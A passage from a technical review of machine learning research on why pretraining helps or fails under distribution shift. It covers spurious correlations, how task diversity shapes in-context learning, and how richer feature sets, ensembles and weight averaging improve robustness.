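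Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, found a similar pattern in images. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most water birds are pasted onto water backgrounds and most land birds onto land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. After fine-tuning, a vision transformer pretrained on 1.3 million images had a worst-group accuracy of 44.6%, while one of the same size pretrained on 12.8 million reached 89.3%. Average accuracy also rose, from 85.9% to 96.8%. The two models were pretrained with different augmentations, so the amount of data may not account for the whole gain. Worst-group accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the 56 counterexamples.

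Tu and colleagues conclude that pretraining does not enable extrapolation. This seems to contradict the rule, partly because they define extrapolation more narrowly, as handling a pattern with no examples in the fine-tuning data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use the word for generalizing from a handful of examples, and they argue that an in-support shift is nearly out-of-support when counterexamples are very rare. One exception in their tint experiment fits this argument. Effective robustness stayed near zero as they strengthened the correlation between tint and class, but rose when 90% of the training images had their class's tint. They suspect that pretraining helps somewhat in such cases but does not remove the underlying bias.

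This reading lets the rule stand but makes it less precise. Pretraining gave some effective robustness when 10% of the images had random tints, but little on CelebA, where blond men are rarer than that. So the rarity of counterexamples can't be the only thing that matters. How easily the pretrained model can learn from them must also matter, and the theorem has no term for that.

### What the theorem leaves out

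Logistic regression uses fixed features, but pretraining changes a neural network's features and can make a core feature easier to use than a spurious one. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes an experiment in which a classifier for dogs and cats could use either the animal or an artificial shortcut. A network trained from scratch relied on the shortcut, while one pretrained on ImageNet, which includes dogs and cats, relied more on the animal. This fits a strict reading of the rule only if training images that contradicted the shortcut were absent or very rare.

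The theorem also assumes that the training data fill their subspace. But 64 images span at most 64 directions, while the last layer of a large network may receive hundreds or thousands of features. Even a new photo from the training distribution then lies partly outside the subspace, which helps explain why pretraining raises ID accuracy as well. With so many features, a linear classifier can often separate the training classes perfectly. The logistic loss then has no minimum, because larger weights always reduce it, and the theorem no longer applies. All but the smallest of the models that Ghosal and colleagues pretrained on the larger dataset reached 100% training accuracy on Waterbirds.

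The theorem describes the final weights, not how long training takes to reach them. Suppose one training photo in 1,000 is a night photo. Eye spacing now varies in the data, so its final weight no longer depends on pretraining. But such rare photos have only a weak effect on that weight, and training may stop long before it reaches its final value, so a direction with little variation behaves for a while like one with none.

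Two findings are consistent with this explanation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that CLIP kept substantial effective robustness even on the spurious tint shift when they fine-tuned it briefly or with a low learning rate, though its accuracy was generally lower on both test sets. Tu and colleagues found that BERT's accuracy on MNLI leveled off after about three passes through the data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth, because the model learned the rare counterexamples more slowly.

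### Recent tests

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, tested 26 methods on spurious correlations, uneven data, unseen attribute values and combinations of these. Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy under every type of shift. For ResNet-18, a standard network, average accuracy over five datasets rose from 62.4% to 81.5%. This need not contradict the rule, because 1% of the training images in the spurious-correlation tests were counterexamples, which puts those tests in the range where Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect some benefit. The study also doesn't correct for ID accuracy, so it can't show how much of the gain is effective robustness. Spurious correlations remained the hardest type of shift, harder than the other two combined.

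Fine-tuning data can strongly shape how a language model behaves on familiar kinds of input. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined why the language model Tülu 3 tended to add "I hope it is correct" to its answers to two-part math problems. Models fine-tuned on data without the phrase never used it, so the habit didn't come from pretraining. When the researchers varied the number of training answers with and without the phrase, how often the model used it changed accordingly.

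Larger models aren't reliably protected either. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) raised the share of spurious examples in an instruction-following task from 10% to 90%. With one common training method, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.2% for a 70-billion-parameter model and from 37.4% to 35.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) audited the worst-group performance of 194 models and concluded that making models larger is not enough to mitigate bias.

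Scale can help once the fine-tuning data are better balanced. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable way of balancing the classes. The right way depended on whether the larger class contained counterexamples. In CelebA, discarding photos of people who aren't blond until the classes were equal in size kept all the blond men and raised their share of the data. In Waterbirds, the same procedure discarded land birds, including many of the few that appeared on water, and worst-group accuracy fell.

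## How varied must pretraining tasks be before models generalize beyond them?

A new task may use photos like those in pretraining but depend on different features. Suppose the park service has a model pretrained to name species and now wants to know which animals are injured. The photos come from the same cameras, so pretraining already covered this kind of input. But the model can only detect injuries if its pretraining tasks led it to learn features that reveal them.

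### A feature that no task uses

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) worked out in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* how varied the pretraining tasks must be. They assume that all tasks have the same input distribution and share a feature map h, which turns an input x into r features. Each task j has its own last-layer weights αⱼ, so its labels depend on αⱼ·h(x). The learner fits the features and weights to n examples from each of t pretraining tasks, then adapts to a new task by linear probing on m examples.

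Let A be the matrix whose rows are the weights of the t tasks. When the last layers are linear, the measure of task diversity is:

ν = smallest singular value of AᵀA/t

For any direction v of length 1 in feature space, the average of (αⱼ·v)² over the tasks measures how heavily they use that direction. The value of ν is this average for the direction they use least. For logistic regression on d-dimensional inputs with linear features, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

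excess error on the new task ≤ (1/ν) · (√(dr²/(nt)) + √(r/n)) + √(r/m)

Without pretraining, the corresponding bound is √(d/m), which is much larger when the inputs have many more dimensions than there are features.

Suppose the three relevant features are body outline, coat pattern and posture. One pretraining task uses only outline, with weights (1, 0, 0), and another uses only coat pattern, with weights (0, 1, 0). Then AᵀA/2 has ½, ½ and 0 on its diagonal, so ν = 0. The new task, recognizing injuries, uses only posture, with weights (0, 0, 1). The pretraining labels would be the same if the third feature were the brightness of the sky, so the learner can't discover posture from them, however many photos it sees. If the frozen features contain no information about posture, training a new last layer can't recover it.

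The table shows how other pretraining tasks change the bound when d = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000. The formula omits constants, so only the relative sizes of the values in the last column are meaningful.

| Pretraining tasks | ν | 1/ν | Pretraining term of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0 | infinite | none |
| The same two and (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 1/15 | 15 | 0.85 |
| The same two and (0, 0, 1) | 1/3 | 3 | 0.17 |
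| 99 tasks that use only outline or coat pattern, and (0, 0, 1) | 1/100 | 100 | 1.12 |

The last two rows have the same number of examples of the posture task, but the bound is more than six times as large with 100 tasks as with three. Like the density-ratio bound, it allows for the worst case, in which all the error on the 100 tasks falls on the only one that uses posture.

Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that an earlier general bound shrank only as the number of tasks grew, no matter how many examples each task had. Under their diversity condition, more examples per task also help, so a few tasks can be enough if together they use every feature. The paper leaves fine-tuning to future work.

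### Linear functions as a laboratory

Real pretraining data don't come with a list of tasks and their weights, so researchers have studied task diversity through in-context learning, in a setting where they can choose every task. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, receives several input-output pairs in its prompt and predicts the output for another input, without any change to its weights. In the simplest version, each prompt's task is a hidden weight vector w, and the output for each input x is w·x plus noise. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies the diversity condition to this setting and notes that very long prompts from only a few tasks can reduce the pretraining error to zero without helping much on new tasks.

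Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, proved what happens in a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention. If all the pretraining tasks lie in one r-dimensional subspace, and the test tasks lie in another at an angle θ to it, then even with unlimited examples in the prompt:

test error = r · sin²θ + noise variance

The error arises because the model learns to project its estimate of the task weights w onto the subspace spanned by the pretraining tasks. If those tasks use only the first two of three features, the model estimates the weights (0.8, 0, 0.6) of a new task as (0.8, 0, 0), which adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the squared error. It estimates (0, 0, 1) as (0, 0, 0), which adds 1.

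The result changes when the pretraining tasks come from several subspaces. Kwon and colleagues proved that, given long enough prompts, the error can approach the noise level on any task in the subspaces' combined span, even if no pretraining task mixed them. They found the same pattern with a small GPT-2 model (a standard transformer) and curves built from three cosine waves. A model pretrained on multiples of only one wave failed on mixtures of the three, but one pretrained on multiples of each wave separately had negligible error on all the mixtures.

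### Memorizing tasks or learning the method

A transformer can do well on its pretraining tasks without learning a method that works on other tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compares transformers with two ideal methods. One keeps a list of the pretraining tasks and averages them, giving each a weight that falls exponentially with its squared error on the examples in the prompt. The other is ridge regression, which estimates the regression coefficients w from the examples alone and shrinks the estimate slightly toward zero.

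Suppose every pretraining task has a slope of either 1 or −1, and a prompt comes from a new task with a slope of 2. The list method settles on 1, no matter how many examples the prompt contains. Ridge regression in one dimension estimates the slope as Σxy / (Σx² + noise variance). With a noise variance of 0.25, one example with x = 1 and y = 2 gives 2/1.25 = 1.6, and four such examples give 8/4.25 ≈ 1.9.

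The experiments used eight-dimensional inputs, up to 16 examples per prompt and about 128 million pretraining prompts. The researchers varied only the number of distinct tasks among those prompts. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer matched the list method, so it did very well on pretraining tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved toward ridge regression.

Adding more prompts without adding tasks showed where the threshold lies. Below 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra prompts moved the transformer toward the list method. Above 2¹⁵ (32,768), they moved it toward ridge regression and improved its performance on new tasks. The list method has the lowest possible pretraining error, so a transformer above the threshold generalizes because it doesn't fully minimize that error.

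Eight tasks are enough to span eight dimensions, so spanning can't explain a threshold in the thousands. Spanning matters more directly in the linear-attention model that Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) analyze. Their paper, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extends work by Lu and others. One of its main quantities is κ, the ratio of tasks to dimensions. When κ is below 1, the tasks can't span the space and ν is zero. When κ is above 1 and the weights are independent standard normal numbers, ν is close to (1 − 1/√κ)² in high dimensions, which is 0.25 with four tasks per dimension and 0.81 with a hundred.

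The gap probably arises because the linear model is too small to store a list of its training tasks. Its trainable parameters reduce to a d × (d + 1) matrix, or 72 numbers in eight dimensions, while a full transformer can store thousands of tasks. Raventós and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. A smaller transformer had a threshold of only about 2,900 tasks. Adding layers or widening them raised the threshold, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered it. The number of tasks needed therefore depends on the model as well as the data.

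### The number of tasks and their spread

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the pretraining tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) left part of the task space out of pretraining. Each task was a weight vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so the possible tasks formed the surface of a sphere. They pretrained 12 transformers on tasks from caps of different sizes on this sphere. A cap's size is the angle from its center to its edge, so a 180° cap is the whole sphere.

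Transformers pretrained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on tasks inside the cap and worse on tasks outside it. Those pretrained on caps of about 120° or more did about equally well on all tasks, including those nearly opposite the center of the cap. With noisy labels, the transition moved to about 135°.

These caps cover more of the task space than their angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap of 120° already contains 94% of the surface and a cap of 135° contains more than 99%. The models still had to extrapolate a long way, since the farthest test tasks were more than 50° from any task in the 120° cap, but they extrapolated that far only after pretraining on nearly all the task space. Some generalization appeared well before the transition, starting with caps of 45°, which contain less than 1% of the surface.

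Even a 15° cap spans all ten dimensions, though very unevenly. The average squared weight in any direction perpendicular to its center is about 0.006, compared with 0.1 for the whole sphere. So the small caps satisfy the spanning condition in principle, but full transformers still specialize. On tasks within the cap, the specialized models beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, when prompts were short, because there were fewer possibilities to rule out.

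Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and the size of the cap across 480 models. Models trained on too few tasks memorized them. Those trained on many tasks from a small cap generalized only to new tasks inside that cap. They generalized to the whole sphere when the tasks were both numerous and widely spread.

How often each task appears matters too. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) pretrained transformers to predict what an output would have been if its input had been different. They measured diversity as e^H, where H is the entropy of the distribution of pretraining tasks. Four equally common tasks score 4, but if one makes up 97% of the data and the others 1% each, the score is about 1.2. Models pretrained with higher diversity by this measure had lower error both in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

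### How low diversity damages features

A model may fail on new combinations because its features are poor, or because its last layer is poor even though its features are good. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, separated these possibilities in small four-layer transformers. They generated artificial text from 10 templates and 100 facts. A fact is a pair of tokens, such as a country and its capital. A template produces random filler tokens and has two slots for the pair, so the same fact can appear in different templates, as it might in a travel guide or a news report.

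The diversity level is the share of templates in which each fact appears during pretraining. At 0.1, each fact appears in one of the ten templates, and at 0.9 it appears in nine. Each fact and each template appears about equally often at every level, so only the combinations change. In the out-of-distribution test, the model receives the first half of a sequence, including the first token of a fact, in a template that never contained that fact in training. It has to complete the sequence with suitable filler and put the fact's second token in the right place.

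After 30,000 training steps, the models recalled facts perfectly in familiar templates at every diversity level. In unfamiliar templates, the effect of low diversity depended on how the templates differed from one another.

| What differs between templates | Recall of facts at low diversity | Filler at low diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Filler patterns only | Slightly delayed | Moves away from the correct pattern |
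| Positions of the slots only | Fails severely | Largely unaffected |
| Both | Fails | Moves away from the correct pattern |

Recall failed at diversity levels of 0.2 and below, and the model got the filler wrong below 0.3. Facts and templates form a grid like the earlier one of shapes and colors, where a learner could fill in the missing cells only if the known cells linked everything together. At 0.1, each fact appears in only one template, so nothing links the templates. At 0.2, each fact links two templates, and 100 random links almost certainly join all ten, but recall still failed when the slots varied. Behnia and colleagues argue that a solution that generalizes fits the training data perfectly at every diversity level, but low diversity makes training end up at a different one.

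The researchers then took a model pretrained at a diversity level of 0.1, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained that layer from scratch on data with a level of 0.9. Performance in unfamiliar templates barely improved. When they used frozen features from a model pretrained at 0.9, a last layer trained only on data with a level of 0.1 reached perfect performance. Low-diversity pretraining had therefore mainly harmed the features. But when the researchers unfroze the good features and continued training on the low-diversity data, performance dropped, so varied pretraining did not prevent later narrow training from degrading the features.

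For templates that differed in both ways, the researchers also trained models at 0.1 with some parts of the network copied from a model trained at 0.9. Copying either the attention patterns or the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) largely repaired the filler and the placement of facts. Recall improved only when they copied the last layer as well. Copying the last layer alone was not enough, which suggests that recall depends on the features and the last layer developing together.

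### When more variety costs something

High diversity slowed learning in the same experiments. After 3,000 steps, models with intermediate diversity recalled facts best. By 16,000 steps, the high-diversity models had made up for their slow start, while most of the low-diversity models had stopped improving. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a related drawback in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. More diverse training reduced the drop in performance when the tasks changed. A little diversity also helped agents learn a series of new task distributions, but a lot of it made that learning harder.

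Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, studied a trade-off between robustness and the number of pretraining tasks. Consider an ideal learner that treats the pretraining distribution π as its prior belief about which task it faces. They proved that, after T examples, its expected error in identifying a new task θ* has an upper bound whose leading term is proportional to:

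log(1/π(θ*)) / T

A heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme tasks a higher density. The table compares a normal distribution with a heavy-tailed one of the same variance (a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom).

| Distance of the new task from the center, in standard deviations | log(1/π), normal | log(1/π), heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 50.9 | 9.7 |

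The normal distribution requires about five times as many prompt examples to reduce this term to the same level at ten standard deviations, but it has a slight advantage at one standard deviation.

A finite sample of pretraining tasks represents a heavy-tailed distribution less reliably than a light-tailed one. Azizian and Hasan bound the gap between a model's error on its pretraining tasks and its error on new tasks from the same distribution. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N pretraining tasks. For the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, it also includes a factor of δ^(−1/q), where q is the highest power of task size that still has a finite average. For δ = 1%, this factor is 10 when q = 2 and 1.6 when q = 10. If nothing else in the bound depended on q, the distribution with q = 2 would need about 40 times as many pretraining tasks to reach the same bound.

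Both results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that every model faces the trade-off, but transformers showed it in experiments. With unlimited pretraining tasks, pretraining on heavy-tailed task distributions led to lower error on distant tasks and higher error on nearby ones. With few pretraining tasks, the advantage on distant tasks disappeared.

Mixing different types of task may add less error than this suggests. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) proves that the uncertainty due to such a mixture shrinks exponentially toward zero as the prompt includes more examples. The remaining error depends on how hard the true task is. An ideal learner can therefore quickly identify the type of task, but a trained transformer must come close to that ideal to do the same.

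The benefit of extra pretraining tasks also depends on how well they match the test tasks. Letey and colleagues derived a formula for the error of their linear-attention model when pretraining and test tasks have different distributions. More pretraining tasks lower the error if the two distributions emphasize the same directions, but can raise it if they don't.

A calculation for a single direction suggests why. Suppose the pretraining weights in that direction have variance g, and measuring the weight from the examples in the prompt gives an error variance of 0.1. The best estimate for pretraining tasks multiplies the measured weight by g/(g + 0.1). If g = 1, the estimate keeps 91% of the measured weight, but if g = 0.01, it keeps only 9%. A model that has learned precisely how little the weights vary in a direction during pretraining will nearly ignore that direction, so it will do poorly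 on test tasks that depend on it.

The simplest measure of misalignment in this setting is the sum of h/g from the coverage analysis, with h and g now describing the task weights instead of the inputs. In a two-layer nonlinear transformer, this sum had a rank correlation of 0.96 with test error. A more elaborate measure that accounts for the limited number of tasks and examples had a correlation of 0.99.

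Letey and colleagues calculated that when there are few pretraining tasks, concentrating them on the strongest test directions can give lower error than drawing them from the test distribution, because the model learns a few directions well instead of many poorly. This advantage shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and too much concentration leaves out directions that matter at test time.

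## Why would a richer set of features survive a shift?

A network can drop a feature that predicts the label well if its other features make that one redundant. A rich representation contains several features that each predict the training label, including ones that are redundant on the training distribution.

Suppose that body outline, coat pattern and background each have the value 1 for every deer in the park service's day photos and −1 for every fox. A last layer that uses only one of these features classifies every day photo correctly, and so does one that gives each a weight of ⅓. In a new photo, a deer appears against the kind of background the foxes had. A network that kept only the background feature scores it −1 and classifies it as a fox, while one that kept all three scores it ⅓ + ⅓ − ⅓ = ⅓ and still classifies it as a deer. If k features have equal weights and m of them reverse,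 a deer's score is 1 − 2m/k, so the answer stays correct as long as fewer than half reverse.

### Why one training run drops features

Zhang and Bottou define precisely what it means for a feature to add nothing. Let C_P(Φ) be the lowest expected loss that a linear last layer can reach on a distribution P using the set of features Φ. A feature φ adds nothing on P if:

C_P(Φ with φ) = C_P(Φ)

An extra feature can't raise this loss, because the last layer can give it a weight of zero. If two training runs both reach the lowest loss that any features allow, combining their features can't lower it further. The two sets then carry equivalent information about the training distribution P, even if one run learned an object's outline and the other learned its background. But this equivalence holds only for P, so one set may be far more useful than the other after a shift.

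Nothing in training favors keeping a feature that doesn't lower the loss, and weight decay tends to remove it. Zhang and Bottou trained a small network on CIFAR-10, then used linear probing to adapt it to the classes of CIFAR-100. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%.

Yang, Zhang and Bottou (2025), in *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For*, note that weight decay prunes features in the earlier layers but spreads weight over all the available features in the last layer. In the deer example, three equal weights of ⅓ have a sum of squares of ⅓, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1. So a last layer may well spread its weight over redundant features if the earlier layers have kept them.

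### The same network with different random seeds

If each run keeps a somewhat arbitrary subset of the useful features, several runs together should have more of them. Zhang and Bottou tested this by training copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seeds. The researchers concatenated the copies' features and used linear probing on each new dataset, including iNaturalist 2018, a collection of photos of plant and animal species.

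| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% |
| One, twice as wide | 93.9 million | 77.58% | 37.34% | 72.65% |
| One, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.46% | 38.71% | 74.81% |
| Four, trained jointly | 94 million | 75.62% | 41.89% | 74.06% |
| Four, trained separately | 94 million | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% |
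| Ten, trained separately | 235 million | 78.36% | 49.65% | 79.61% |

Four separately trained networks beat a single network of the same size by less than a point on ImageNet, but by 9 points on iNaturalist. A network four times as wide supplies its last layer with as many features as the four separate ones and still does 8 points worse, so the number of features doesn't explain the gap. Joint training also loses much of the benefit. When the researchers trained four networks as one, the combined model relied mostly on one of them, and the networks' individual accuracies differed by as much as 73 points.

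A further experiment suggests that a network learns many useful features during a training run but doesn't keep them. The researchers saved five snapshots of a network during one run with a high learning rate, and combined their features to recognize new classes from one or five examples each. The combined snapshots did about as well as five separately trained networks, and much better than the best single snapshot.

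Yang and colleagues also held computation roughly constant. Five networks, trained for 80,000 steps each, reached 46.2% on iNaturalist, while one network trained for 450,000 steps reached 33.7%. On ImageNet, the single network was slightly better, at 78.4% compared with 77.8%.

These experiments train the last layer on labeled examples from the new dataset, so they show that the features contain useful information, but not that a classifier trained only on the original data would use it. The tissue images of Camelyon17 provide a stricter test, because the labels keep their meaning and none of the training data comes from the test hospital. Zhang and Bottou found that a single network averaged 66.6% accuracy at the unseen hospital, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points between runs. Starting from the combined features of 20 networks raised the average to 76.5% and cut the standard deviation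 to 0.5. Bonsai, a method that reweights the data so that each new round of training finds different features, reached 78.2% with only two rounds.

Training with different seeds can't help if every run learns the same feature. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, revisits an earlier experiment in which each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photo of a car or truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but all the networks, and ensembles of them, relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle. Yunis then trained a series of networks, preventing each from using the main weight directions of its predecessors. The later networks began to rely on the vehicle.

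In larger image networks, that method did only slightly better than different seeds alone. It scored 30.4% on a new task, compared with 29.8% for ten networks with different seeds and 25.1% for a single much wider network. Penalizing each new network for having features similar to earlier networks' did substantially better than different seeds alone. In language modeling, none of the methods Yunis tried for encouraging diversity clearly beat different seeds.

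### When two wrong models have a right average

Combining models can help even if some of the extra features are spurious. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to differences in the models' errors. Suppose the models classify a photo of a deer. Each model gives the deer class a score of 1 because of the animal's shape, but gives a wrong class a higher score because of a spurious feature.

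| | Deer | Fox | Boar | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, misled by the background | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | Fox |
| Model 2, misled by the fur color | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | Boar |
| Average of models 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Deer |
| Model 3, also misled by the background | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | Fox |
| Average of models 1 and 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | Fox |

Models 1 and 2 both give the deer a score of 1, so averaging them keeps that score at 1 and halves each wrong score. Models 1 and 3 share a spurious feature, so averaging them changes nothing, and adding more models with the same feature wouldn't help.

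The average also depends on the models having similar confidence. If we multiply all of model 2's scores by 3, its prediction stays the same, but the average becomes (2, 0.75, 2.25) and the answer becomes boar. In this example, the average fails whenever one model's scores are more than twice as large as the other's.

Lin and colleagues extend the example to a simple statistical model with three classes. Each feature adds one point to the class it indicates. Core features always indicate the true class, and spurious features also do so in training. After the shift, each spurious feature independently loses its link with the label with probability p. If it does, it indicates one of the three classes at random, so it indicates each wrong class with probability p/3.

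Take a model with two core and three spurious features. It errs if all three spurious features indicate the same wrong class, which then wins by 3 points to 2. If two indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other, the result is a 2–2 tie, which the model gets wrong half the time. Adding up these cases gives:

error of one model = 2(p/3)³ + ½ · 6(p/3)³ = 5(p/3)³

Averaging two such models with no features in common gives four core and six spurious features. Now at least five of the six spurious features must indicate the same wrong class to outscore the true one, while four can only produce a tie. The same kind of count gives:

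error of the average = 6(p/3)⁵ + 17(p/3)⁶

At p = 0.9, the error falls from 13.5% to 2.7%, and simulations by Lin and colleagues came within 0.1 percentage points of both figures. The error of the average is 5.4% if the two models share one core and one spurious feature, and it stays at 13.5% if they share all their features.

The researchers then tested the idea on images of handwritten digits with 32 colored patches. In training, the color of every patch matched the digit. At test time, each patch had an 80% chance of taking a random color. In a second version, all the patches had the same color, so there was only one spurious feature.

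| | One model | Average of 2 | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 independent patches | 49.3% | 56.0% | 64.9% |
| One shared color | 27.9% | 27.8% | 27.8% |

With one shared color, the color still matches the digit in 20% of the test images, and by chance in a tenth of the rest, for a total of 28%. The models' accuracy is almost exactly the same, so they seem to have ignored the digit's shape. With 32 patches, even one model does better because it has learned several of the patches.

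In both the calculation and the patches, spurious features fail independently. In real shifts, they often fail together. Nightfall changes the background, the fur color and the contrast at once, and if these changes all favor the same wrong class, having more such features won't help. The theory therefore gives average performance over random shifts, with no guarantee for the worst one.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

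A related method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version into a single network. Lin and colleagues tested it on CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet. The last column gives the average accuracy on five shifted test sets, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.1% |
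| Fine-tuned CLIP | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| Average of their weights | 81.7% | 63.0% |

A substantial part of the gain came from images that both original models got wrong, as the theory predicts if the two models rely on different spurious features. Maps of the image regions that influenced each model also suggested that they used different features.

Averaging weights often works better under distribution shift than averaging predictions. Lin and colleagues offer an explanation based on a model with two sets of weights, one that selects features and one that turns them into class scores. When predictions are averaged, a feature that both models learned has twice the influence of a feature that only one learned. Averaging weights doubles the shared feature's relative strength in both sets, so it has four times the influence of the unshared one. This helps if the shared features are mostly core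 features. In one of their examples, each model has 5 core and 20 spurious features, and the two models share 4 core features and 1 spurious feature. At p = 0.9, the theory gives accuracies of 94.3% for each model, 98.3% for averaged predictions and 99.2% for averaged weights.

Weight averaging usually requires models that started from the same pretrained weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from scratch with different seeds often gives results close to random guessing. The models' confidence also affects how well averaging works. On ImageNet-A, one of the five shifted sets, fine-tuned CLIP averaged over 70% confidence but only 37% accuracy. Fine-tuning CLIP with two techniques that reduce overconfidence, then averaging as before, raised accuracy on the shifted sets from 63.0% to 64.9%.

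### Can one pretraining run do the same?

Varied data could make a single run keep more features, because features that are redundant on narrow data may be necessary on broader data. If outline identifies every animal in the day photos, coat pattern adds nothing. But if the pretraining data also include animals half hidden by bushes, using coat pattern lowers the loss on those photos, so training favors keeping it. The model then has both features when it returns to day photos, where either would be enough. Training on varied tasks can have a similar effect, since a feature that is redundant for one task may be essential for another.

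More detailed labels can also require a network to learn more features. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization* proves, for a simplified kind of data, that a network pretrained on coarse labels learns only common features well and does poorly on hard test examples, while one pretrained on fine-grained labels also learns rare features and has small error on both easy and hard examples. In an experiment with iNaturalist photos, *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared networks trained to predict an organism's family with ones trained to predict its species. A new classifier on the frozen features identified the species 31.5% of the time after family training and 51.5% after species training. Widening the family-trained network's final features raised its species accuracy by 11 points, so capacity also affects how much information a network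 keeps beyond what its training labels require.

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) found a smaller effect on later learning. Small networks first learned either a rule based on one property or a rule that required combining two. Their features varied along about 1.1 effective dimensions in the first group and 2.9 in the second. On a later task with a simple rule and some exceptions, accuracy on the exceptions was 70.8% for the first group and 73.8% for the second. In similar training, people who first learned the one-property rule also kept a stronger preference for simple rules.

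Varied data don't guarantee that one training run will learn every useful feature. Yang and colleagues construct a counterexample with two features. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) belong to the positive class, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) to the negative class. No straight line separates the classes, so the best linear classifier misclassifies whichever point is rarest. If that point is (−1, 0), checking whether the first feature is above ½ is enough to classify the other three correctly, and a network that favors few features need not learn the second.

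Suppose a later task contains both positive points but only (0, 1) from the negative class, which makes up half the data. The pretraining mixture included this task, and it would be easy with both features. With only the first feature, the negative point lies at 0, between positive points at −1 and 1. The best single threshold still misclassifies one positive point, for an error of 25%. The example depends on a pretraining error above zero and a linear last layer, but it shows how a network can miss a feature even when its pretraining data include a task that needs it.

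Scale hasn't removed the problem in practice either. Zhang and Bottou combined networks pretrained without labels on a billion Instagram images, and the combined features still worked better on new tasks than features from single networks of similar size.

### Redundancy inside pretrained models

Pretrained networks contain a great deal of redundancy. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) describes earlier work in which removing randomly chosen neurons from a pretrained network hardly lowered its accuracy on later tasks. Redundancy alone doesn't show richness in Zhang and Bottou's sense. Ten neurons that all respond to a green background are redundant, but they will fail together when the background changes. To protect the network, features must agree on the training data but fail under different conditions from one another.

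Work on predicting brain activity from the features of pretrained models suggests that later training adds little of this kind of variety. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports training 15 adapters (small sets of additional weights) on the same pretrained model with different seeds. The adapters' changes to the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with one another. Averaging the adapters gained almost nothing, but combining different pretrained models helped.

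Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, looked for a sign of richness that requires no data from the new distribution. They measured effective dimension, which is roughly the number of directions of variation among images of one class that matter for telling classes apart, and how efficiently the network compresses this variation. For each of 20 architectures, they compared two publicly available sets of ImageNet weights, the newer of which always had higher ImageNet accuracy.

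When both measures ranked the same set of weights higher, that set did better on a new dataset in 73% of comparisons, while the set with higher ImageNet accuracy did better in only 37%. For one network, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lowered the effective dimension from 11.1 to 8.6. With a new last layer, the network's accuracy at recognizing aircraft models fell from 42.8% to 25.9%.

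High dimension is not useful in itself, since untrained networks have it too. The relation also failed for blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the original classes, where ID accuracy was the best predictor. These results support richness mainly as an explanation of transfer to new classes. For shifts that leave the classes unchanged, the evidence comes more from Camelyon17 and the experiments with averaging.

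### How this differs from coverage

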